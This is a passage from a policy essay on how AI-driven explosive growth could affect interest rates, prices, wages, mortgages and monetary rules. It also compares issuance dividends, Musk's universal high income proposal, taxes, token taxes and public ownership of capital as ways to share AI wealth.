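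The last row comes from a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Shareholders get most of the gains. Workers, who earn less or fear they soon will, want safe savings and accept almost no return on them. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found instead that interest rates rise before AI arrives if people expect its income to go to those who are already wealthy.

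With a fixed money supply and a σ of 1, the nominal rate stays near 1 percent however fast the economy grows, so even moderate precautionary saving could push it to the zero floor. If fear of losing work lowered real rates by 2 points, the nominal rate would reach the floor at 3 percent growth as well as at 30.

A short burst of growth could have the same effect. Real interest rates depend on how fast people expect their consumption to grow, while prices fall as total output grows. People who see a burst coming spend some of the gains early, so their consumption grows more slowly than output during the burst. If output grows by 30 percent in one year and consumption by 10 percent, then with σ at 1 the real rate is 11 percent, and the nominal rate would have to be about −15 percent.

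Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raised similar doubts with Halperin on their economics podcast (*Basil Halperin*). Benzell described a scenario in which AI takes over at least half of all jobs and the world's savers finance it without interest rates rising much. Fradkin added that the gains might go to very few people and that uncertainty makes people save. Halperin replied that the paper covers only extreme cases, such as 30 percent growth. This leaves more doubt about 10 percent growth, where interest rates could plausibly stay below the growth rate.

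Bond yields have not yet risen on news of progress in AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that the long-run real rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI news.

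Investors may have concluded from these releases that the gains would go to people who save most of their income, which would lower interest rates even if growth rose. They may also have expected consumption to grow more slowly, or thought that AI would make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi could not tell these explanations apart. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download, which complicates these explanations further. These movements are tiny compared with the 29-point rise that the simplest formula predicts for explosive growth, so they are weak evidence about such growth.

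### How interest rates would change velocity

The nominal interest rate is what people give up by holding money that pays no interest. In a textbook model by William Baumol and James Tobin, money holdings are inversely proportional to the square root of that rate. With σ at 0.7 and a fixed money supply, the nominal rate is 2.2 percent at 3 percent growth and 10.7 percent at 30 percent growth. At the higher rate, people would hold less than half as much money relative to their spending, so velocity would more than double.

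If all of that happened in the first year of the boom, prices would rise by about 70 percent that year instead of falling by 23 percent, then fall by 23 percent a year. Most people would probably adjust less than the model assumes, and more slowly, but a fixed money supply could still bring inflation first and deflation later. If the nominal rate instead dropped to zero, people would give up no interest by holding money and might use it for savings. Velocity would then fall, and prices would drop faster than in the first table.

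The incentive would be strongest under a 2 percent inflation target, because money would not gain value. With σ at 1, nominal interest rates would be about 34 percent. Anyone with cash or a deposit that paid no interest would try to spend it or lend it out quickly.

### Money wages when pay lags behind output

Defenders of productivity-driven deflation usually argue that money wages can stay the same while prices fall, as roughly happened in the United States in the late nineteenth century.

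The argument depends on workers getting a stable share of income. If output grows by 30 percent in a year but real pay grows by only 5 percent, the average money wage has to fall by 19 percent under a fixed money supply (1.05/1.30 = 0.808). The table shows the change in money wages at 30 percent output growth for three rates of real pay growth.

| Rule | Real pay rises 30 percent | Real pay rises 5 percent | Real pay does not change |
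|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed money supply | 0 | −19.2 percent | −23.1 percent |
| Gold stock growing 2 percent a year | +2.0 percent | −17.6 percent | −21.5 percent |
| 4 percent nominal GDP target | +4.0 percent | −16.0 percent | −20.0 percent |
| 2 percent inflation target | +32.6 percent | +7.1 percent | +2.0 percent |

In the middle column, real pay rises 5 percent a year, far more than most workers get today. But under the first three rules, employers would have to cut money wages by 16 to 19 percent every year. In the Great Depression, hourly wages in American manufacturing fell by about a fifth over four years.

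If employers can't make such cuts, they may replace workers they would otherwise have kept. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, and next year a machine can do the same job at a real cost 5 percent higher. Under a fixed money supply, the machine will cost about $48,500, so the worker can keep the job only by accepting a lower wage. Under the inflation target, it will cost about $64,300, so the employer can offer a raise.

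A central bank could avoid these cuts by targeting the average money wage instead of total spending. Spending would then have to grow by 23.8 percent a year (1.30/1.05 = 1.238), and prices would fall by just under 5 percent. This is not possible with a fixed money supply. If employment did not change, the labour share would drop from 60 to 48 percent in the first year and to 21 percent after five, and money wages would fall in the same proportion.

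### Fornaro and Wolf's model of an AI slump

The calculations so far assume that output grows. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) show how a falling labour share could prevent this. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the richest 10 percent own all the capital and save much of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. AI raises J, which is both the share of tasks done by machines and the share of income that goes to the machines' owners.

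Since workers spend all their wages, the rest of output has to go to the owners' consumption or to new machines. The owners' income, J × Y, therefore equals what they consume plus what firms invest. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate constant, neither amount changes in the model, and J × Y stays the same. When J rises, output (Y) has to fall:

new output / old output = old J / new J

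In their example, AI raises the capital share from 40 to 43 percent and the economy could produce 10 percent more, but output falls by 7 percent (0.40/0.43 = 0.93). Workers' total income drops by 12 percent, while owners' income is unchanged. Each firm saves money by automating, but together they reduce the wages that pay for their products.

A central bank can turn this slump into a boom by changing the interest rate to keep everyone employed. The real rate it needs rises at first because firms invest in automation, then falls below its starting level because workers buy less. In a version where safe bonds initially return 0.5 percent, the rate reaches zero and the economy still falls into a slump.

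The model also predicts some inflation at the start. AI reduces firms' demand for workers before it makes the economy much more productive, so real wages have to fall for a time to keep everyone employed. Money wages adjust slowly, so prices have to rise to bring real wages down. A fixed money supply would hinder this adjustment, because if prices fell while money wages stayed the same, labour would become more expensive just as firms wanted less of it.

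Fornaro and Wolf do not consider a slump the most likely outcome. Their example is a single 10 percent rise in potential output, and they note that expectations of lasting fast growth could lead owners to invest and consume more. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin doubted the scenario in a widely read essay by Citrini, in which output grows while consumer spending collapses. He argued that someone receives the income from everything the economy sells, so someone must be spending it. Income also equals spending in Fornaro and Wolf's model, but there output falls until the two match.

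### A mortgage over five years of explosive growth

Debt as a whole would be easier to bear than a 73 percent fall in prices suggests. If total spending is constant, so is total money income. An economy that starts out owing two and a half years' income, and neither borrows nor repays, still owes two and a half years' income five years later. The real value of the debt grows 3.7-fold, but so does real income. In the early 1930s, by contrast, total money income fell by about half.

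The average does not show what happens to workers. Suppose output grows by 30 percent a year and real pay by 5 percent. A worker earns $60,000 a year and has just taken out a 25-year, $240,000 mortgage at a fixed 5 percent, with payments of about $17,000 a year. The table shows the worker's position after five years.

| Rule | Yearly pay | Mortgage payments as a share of pay | Remaining debt in years of pay |
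|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60,000 | 28 percent | 4.0 |
| Fixed money supply | $20,600 | 83 percent | 10.3 |
| Gold stock growing 2 percent a year | $22,800 | 75 percent | 9.3 |
| 4 percent nominal GDP target | $25,100 | 68 percent | 8.5 |
| 2 percent inflation target | $84,500 | 20 percent | 2.5 |

Under every rule, the worker's pay buys 28 percent more after five years than it did at the start. But with a fixed money supply, only about $3,600 a year is left after the mortgage payment. That buys as much as $13,400 did at the start, when the worker had $43,000 left, so the worker's standard of living falls by more than two-thirds.

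Refinancing at 1 percent over the remaining 20 years would cut the payments to 57 percent of pay, but a lender might refuse, depending on the home's price. If a $300,000 home loses value in line with average prices, it is worth about $81,000 after five years, while the worker still owes $212,000. If land is scarce enough for the home to keep its money price, the worker can sell it and repay the loan, but other homes will be just as expensive relative to pay.

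The inflation target helps this worker at the lender's expense. With market interest rates at 34 percent, a $240,000 mortgage that a bank had just issued at 5 percent would be worth only about $51,000 to the bank. Banks with many such loans could fail, and few workers could afford a new mortgage. Variable-rate loans would protect the banks, but the borrower's first-year interest would be about $81,000, more than the worker earns. At this rate of growth, even a rule that keeps prices almost stable can cause a debt crisis.

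### Measuring prices when goods change quickly

An inflation target also requires a reliable measure of prices, which is harder to produce when people's purchases change quickly. Suppose households spend half their income on housing and half on AI services. Over a year, housing prices stay the same, while AI services become 90 percent cheaper and people use ten times as much of them. Households still spend half their income on each.

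Last year's purchases would cost 45 percent less at the new prices. This year's purchases cost 82 percent less than they would have at last year's prices. Both figures are correct because they measure the cost of different baskets. Statisticians often take the geometric average of the two price indexes, which gives a fall of 68 percent. To reach 2 percent inflation, the central bank would have to raise total spending by 85 percent on the first measure and more than fivefold on the second.

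Entirely new goods are harder still, because they have no earlier price to compare with. They could also affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues cite work by Philip Trammell showing that a stream of new goods can keep people wanting to spend more, however much they already consume. People would then save as much as before, and real interest rates might not rise with growth. With a fixed money supply, nominal rates would then be more likely to hit the zero floor.

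A fixed money supply needs no price index, and a nominal GDP target needs only a measure of total spending. But people who linked debts to consumer prices to protect themselves from deflation would still need a price index. In the example, a linked debt of $100,000 would shrink to $55,000 under the first price measure and to $18,000 under the second.

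## Sharing AI wealth through new money, taxes or ownership of capital

A central bank that keeps prices stable has to create more money as output grows, and it could pay this money out equally as an issuance dividend. That would share some of the gains from AI without a tax or giving anyone a stake in a company. But the dividend can't exceed the amount people want to add to their money holdings, and they hold less money when interest rates are high.

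### The size of an issuance dividend

Suppose the monetary base equals a share k of annual output and total spending grows at rate m. With constant velocity, the base grows at the same rate, and the new money as a share of that year's output is:

k × m / (1 + m)

To keep prices stable, spending has to grow as fast as output. In the 100-basket example, the monetary base equals 20 percent of output (k) and output grows by 30 percent (m), so the new money is worth six baskets, or 4.6 percent of the larger output. The dividend's share of that output is k × m/(1 + m). Since m/(1 + m) is always less than 1, the dividend's share stays below k however fast the economy grows.

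The table shows the dividend as a percentage of output when prices are stable. The US monetary base was about 6 percent of output before the 2008 financial crisis and is about 17 percent now.

| Output growth | Base of 5 percent | Base of 20 percent | Base of 50 percent | Base of 20 percent that shrinks as interest rates rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 percent | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
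| 30 percent | 1.2 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 1.7 |

The last column applies the Baumol–Tobin model of money holdings, with interest rates of 4, 11 and 31 percent at the three growth rates. People who hold money worth 20 percent of output at the lowest interest rate hold 7 percent at the highest. As a result, a tenfold increase in the growth rate raises the dividend's share of output less than threefold.

At today's money holdings, the US dividend would be about $470 per person in a year of 3 percent growth, $1,560 at 10 percent and $4,680 at 30 percent. If holdings shrank as in the last column, the $4,680 would fall to about $1,700. The dividend also depends on the monetary rule. A fixed money supply yields no dividend. With a monetary base of 20 percent of output, a 4 percent nominal GDP target yields a dividend of 0.8 percent of output at every growth rate, because total spending always grows by 4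 percent a year.

Paying a dividend in new money would be especially difficult at the start of a boom, when people may want to hold less money. If output rises from 100 baskets to 130 and people want to hold only 7 percent of it in money, they need 9.3 coins instead of 20, so the issuer has to withdraw almost 11 coins to keep prices stable before it can pay any dividend. Central banks usually withdraw money by selling the bonds they bought when they created it. An issuer that gave its money away has no bonds to sell, so the government would have to tax or borrow.

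The issuer could pay interest to persuade people to hold its money, as the Federal Reserve does on banks' balances. But 31 percent interest on 20 coins would cost 6.2 coins, more than the six new coins that 30 percent growth allows. American banknotes and coins, which pay no interest, are worth about $2.4 trillion. Increasing that amount by 30 percent would provide about $2,100 per person.

### Musk's claim that payments would not cause inflation

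Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has proposed much larger payments. On April 17, 2026, he called for federal checks to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME" to people who lose work to AI. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* quotes his argument that this would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would make output grow far more than the money supply. He repeated the proposal in a July interview but gave no amount, source of funding or timetable (Barrington, 2026, *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*).

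If the government pays for the checks with new money, prices stay level or fall only if

(1 + μ)(1 + v) ≤ 1 + g

where μ is the growth of the money supply, v the growth of velocity and g the growth of output. Musk's argument assumes that μ will be smaller than g, but μ depends on the size of the checks.

Giving every American adult $60,000 a year in newly created money would cost about $16 trillion, or half of current US output, and would quadruple the monetary base in the first year. With constant velocity and 30 percent economic growth, prices would roughly triple. They would rise less if banks made no new loans with the extra reserves. In that case, the payments would increase the wider money supply, which includes most bank deposits and is about $22 trillion, by about 73 percent, and prices would rise by a third.

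Musk's claim becomes more plausible after many years of explosive growth. If output grew by 30 percent a year and the velocity of money stayed constant, new money could fund a dividend of about $60,000 per adult in the tenth year without causing inflation. If high interest rates led people to hold less money, the dividend would not reach that level until the fourteenth year. Average output would be about $1.6 million per adult by the tenth year, so a $60,000 check would make people far richer than a poor household is today but would equal only about 4 percent of average output per adult.

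The extra output must also arrive before people spend the money and include the things they want to buy. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* argues that AI will not make land in Manhattan or Tokyo more abundant, and that prices depend on where new money enters the economy. Rents could therefore rise while average prices stayed level, and stable average prices would do little to help someone who spends most of their check on rent.

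According to Fortune (2026), Musk also expects deflation because he thinks the money supply can't keep up with output. That is true of gold and Bitcoin, but a central bank can create any number of dollars by crediting accounts. The size of the checks would be a political decision, and voters might well prefer larger ones.

Somebody must therefore be able to take money out of circulation when the checks turn out too large. The basic income scholar Karl Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, accepts that Musk's prediction is possible but calls it wishful thinking. He expects governments will need to tax richer people to limit spending.

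Widerquist also reports that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, compared with more than 9 percent half a century ago. This must be the net cost, which leaves out money that households pay in extra tax and get back as basic income. Giving every adult $16,000 a year, roughly the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost about 14 percent of GDP before taxes. An issuance dividend without taxes would have to cover that full amount, because there would be no tax to recover money from people who don't need it.

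### How much taxes and public ownership could distribute

Taxes and public funds draw on the income that machines and other capital produce, which is a larger source than new money. One way to compare these options is with Korinek's machine economy, in which owners reinvest 90 percent of output and growth is 30 percent.

A public fund that owned a quarter of the machines would receive a quarter of output. If it reinvested 90 percent of this, as other owners do, it could pay out 2.5 percent of output every year and keep its share of the economy, whereas an issuance dividend would pay about 1.6 percent at this economy's interest rate of 35 percent. The fund would own assets worth half a year's output, although the government would first have to buy them or require companies to hand over shares.

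A tax could pay out more than the fund at first. Suppose the government takes 20 percent of output and gives it to people who spend it all, while owners keep consuming 10 percent. Reinvestment drops to 70 percent and growth to 20 percent (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.20). After ten years, output is 6.2 times its starting level instead of 13.8 times, but the tax still pays out 3.6 times as much as the fund. The fund's payout would overtake the tax's about 26 years after the start.

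This example leaves out tax evasion and the cost of running the scheme. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models those losses. In one case, AI raises total consumption tenfold, but households' share falls so far that their consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on AI owners' consumption, with 27 percent of the revenue lost to waste, would leave households consuming 3.5 times as much as before AI. Chen used AI to write most of the paper and reports an error in another of its results, but this calculation is correct on the model's assumptions. Its main weakness is the assumption that the tax does not slow growth or drive owners abroad.

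### Control over capital

Trammell, now at the research organisation Epoch AI, and a colleague compare proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces most income. The order below, from least to most control, comes from Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*:

1. Philanthropy, where owners choose to give money away.
2. Universal basic income, where the government pays everyone cash.
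3. A sovereign wealth fund, where the government owns capital and pays out the returns.
4. Universal basic capital, where each person owns shares and can vote them.
5. Universal basic capital with "kill switches", where people can also shut down some of the machines they own.

Like basic income, an issuance dividend gives people cash. They can vote for the politicians who set the payment, but they have no vote in the AI companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives the state a shareholder's vote, and the fund still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. A fund that uses its votes aggressively on citizens' behalf might even give them more influence than they would have as millions of separate small shareholders.

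Control matters most if people lose the bargaining power that comes from work. People living on a basic income have no equivalent of a strike, and kill switches are an extreme way to replace that power. Trammell and Ho also see reason for optimism in the large payments rich countries already make to elderly and disabled people whose labour earns little.

They also ask why the government should hand out capital when people could buy it with their basic income. Some people might save too little, and concentrated ownership could give a few owners dangerous political power. Large funds can also buy stakes in private companies that small investors can't.

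OpenAI's Sam Altman, who once promoted basic income, now prefers "collective ownership", according to Fortune (2026). The investor Vinod Khosla still favours a basic income. He thinks money will stop mattering by 2036 only if politics allows abundance to be shared (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

### Modelled effects on inequality

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model to compare the main policies. Production needs physical capital, such as computers and robots, and instructions from either people or AI. Once AI can do all essential tasks, companies can copy its software onto any available hardware. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100 percent. The table shows the effects in that final stage, with the revenue from taxes and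 permits paid out equally.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Selling permits to build computers and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
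| Tax on AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged |

For example, suppose all income comes from capital and the government takes half of it to pay everyone equally. Someone with no capital receives half the average income, while someone who owns ten times the average capital receives 5.5 times the average income. Basic capital could produce the same incomes, but the poorer person would own the assets that generate theirs. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again.

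The model gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it assumes that people keep control of AI. Several of the taxes would need international agreement, because owners can move capital abroad.

A basic income has to grow with the economy to keep its effect, and capital owners would have reason to lobby against increases. A central bank rule that keeps total spending constant could help. If the government pays $10,000 a year and prices are stable, the payment falls from 10 percent of an average income of $100,000 to 2.7 percent after five years of 30 percent growth. Under the constant-spending rule, average money income stays at $100,000 and the payment stays at 10 percent. Its purchasing power grows with output without new legislation, although taxes still have to fund it.

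### Taxes on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on AI tokens, the small units of text that models process and companies bill for. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charges $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies could collect it too.

Companies could under-report their tokens to lower their tax. Irwin and colleagues would first have cloud providers check the counts, then charge a standard rate for each type of model if that fails, and let auditors inspect the model only as a last resort. Reliable checks from outside the model do not exist yet, and firms that run open models on their own computers could avoid the cloud providers. The United States threatened tariffs in response to European taxes on digital services and might do the same over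 a token tax.

This proposal seems to conflict with the finding that taxing AI software does not reduce inequality in the long run, partly because the two taxes cover different things. The price of a token includes the cost of the hardware that produces it, so a token tax would also fall on some of the income that Growiec and colleagues expect to grow. But it would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products. If households spent 5 percent of GDP directly on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise only 0.5 percent of GDP, about as much as an issuance dividend at 3 percent growth.

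### Countries that collect little tax

Halperin would leave redistribution to "fiscal policymakers". In his Mercatus Center interview, he said that surprisingly little research exists on the best way to do it. In theory, he would tax the people who gain from AI, without damaging the economy too much, and share the money across the whole world. He did not know how to do this in practice.

The case for using new money is strongest where governments can't raise enough in taxes. Many poor countries collect less than 15 percent of GDP in taxes, because much of the population works informally and tax offices are weak. A central bank can create money without knowing anyone's income, and people without bank accounts can receive it by mobile phone.

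The amounts would still be small. In a country with output of $2,000 per person and a monetary base of 10 percent of output, growth of 10 percent would support a dividend of about $20 per person a year. The government could pay more by allowing inflation, but that would tax people who hold cash, many of them poor, and encourage them to switch to dollars. In the 10 percent row of the earlier table, raising inflation from zero to 10 percent would increase the dividend only from 1.1 to 1.5 percent of output.

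New local money also can't capture profits that AI companies earn abroad. A token tax might capture some of those profits, because a tax office would deal with a few large companies instead of millions of workers. Shares in a global fund would capture more, but richer countries would have to agree to provide the shares.

### Who changed the rules, and who lost

An issuance dividend would have to survive political and economic crises. The table compares the main changes in the earlier cases.

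| Rule | Who could change it | What led to the change | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement of greenbacks, halted in 1868 | Congress | Falling prices and angry debtors | Creditors who wanted a faster return to gold |
| Silver purchases, ended in 1893 | Congress | A run on the Treasury's gold | Silver producers and indebted farmers |
| Gold at $20.67 an ounce, abandoned in 1933 | The president and Congress, with the Supreme Court's later approval | Bank runs and four years of deflation | People who surrendered gold, and some bondholders |
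| Hong Kong's currency board, adjusted in 1998 | Appointed officials | Speculation against the currency and shares | Hedge funds betting on a fall |
| One peso to the dollar, abandoned in 2002 | Argentina's Congress and president | Recession and a shortage of dollars | Savers without debts, and taxpayers |
| Bitcoin's transaction record, reversed in 2010 | Nakamoto and miners | A software bug | Miners on the abandoned chain |
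| Ethereum's rewards, changed in 2022 | Developers, node operators and large holders | A planned switch from miners to validators | Miners |
| Worldcoin's release schedule, changed in 2024 | Investors and staff | The approaching release of their first tokens | Investors and staff, who had to wait longer |

Governments broke their largest promises when keeping them would have bankrupted many borrowers or when reserves were running out. An issuance dividend does not promise to exchange money for anything, so a shortage of reserves would threaten it less. But it would face more pressure for larger payments, because almost everyone would gain from them at first. In most of these cases, the people who lost the most had little influence over the decision. The exception is Worldcoin's insiders, who accepted a delay that raised the price of their own tokens.

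### What an issuance dividend would need

The issuer first needs a measure of output that people trust. At 30 percent annual growth, output rises by almost 7 percent in a quarter, so official figures would be out of date when published. If the monetary base is 20 percent of output and the issuer overestimates growth by 10 percentage points, it creates extra money worth about 2 percent of the starting year's output. The issuer could use total spending instead, which requires no price index. With either measure, the statisticians would need protection from politicians who wanted to announce a larger dividend.

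The dividend also needs a register that lists every person exactly once. Governments already have such registers, but they contain errors. In 2020 the US Treasury sent pandemic payments worth about $1.4 billion to almost 1.1 million people who had died. AI makes it easier to forge documents and invent people, while stricter checks would exclude some real people. Paying the dividend every year, instead of as a single grant, would let newborns join on the same terms as everyone else.

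A separate body would have to apply the formula and be able to withdraw money as well as create it. The government could give the body bonds to sell when people want to hold less money. Taxpayers would pay the interest on any bonds it sold, so even this dividend would ultimately rely on taxes.

Finally, people need to know how the formula can change. A notice period of several years would give borrowers and lenders time to adjust. An emergency procedure would still be necessary, because a mistake during explosive growth could halve or double prices before the notice period ended.

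### Hard and adjustable rules when AI concentrates power

If a few companies earn most of the income, they could use it to influence whoever controls the money supply. A government that could easily change the rule for issuing new money might then spend that money on data centres instead of paying it to citizens. A rule that is very hard to change would prevent this, but it would also protect any mistake in the original design, such as Bitcoin's unequal starting distribution. It could also force an economy through deflation that makes debts impossible to repay.

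A compromise is to make it hard to change who receives new money but easier to change how much is created. A constitution could require the issuer to divide all new money equally, while a central bank decided the amount. Officials could then respond to a slump or a change in velocity, but they could not give the money to a favoured company. Hong Kong's constitution similarly requires full backing for the currency but leaves the exchange rate to officials.

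The gold clause cases showed that legal protection has limits, and those limits also apply when the public owns capital. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year because the constitutional protection did not extend to the dividend.

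Alaskans could vote the governor out, and he did not win a second term. But people whose work no longer had much value might have less influence over a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies. Irwin and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, and conclude that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. The same argument applies to an issuance dividend or a public fund, because voters could secure either more easily while employers and governments still depend on their work.
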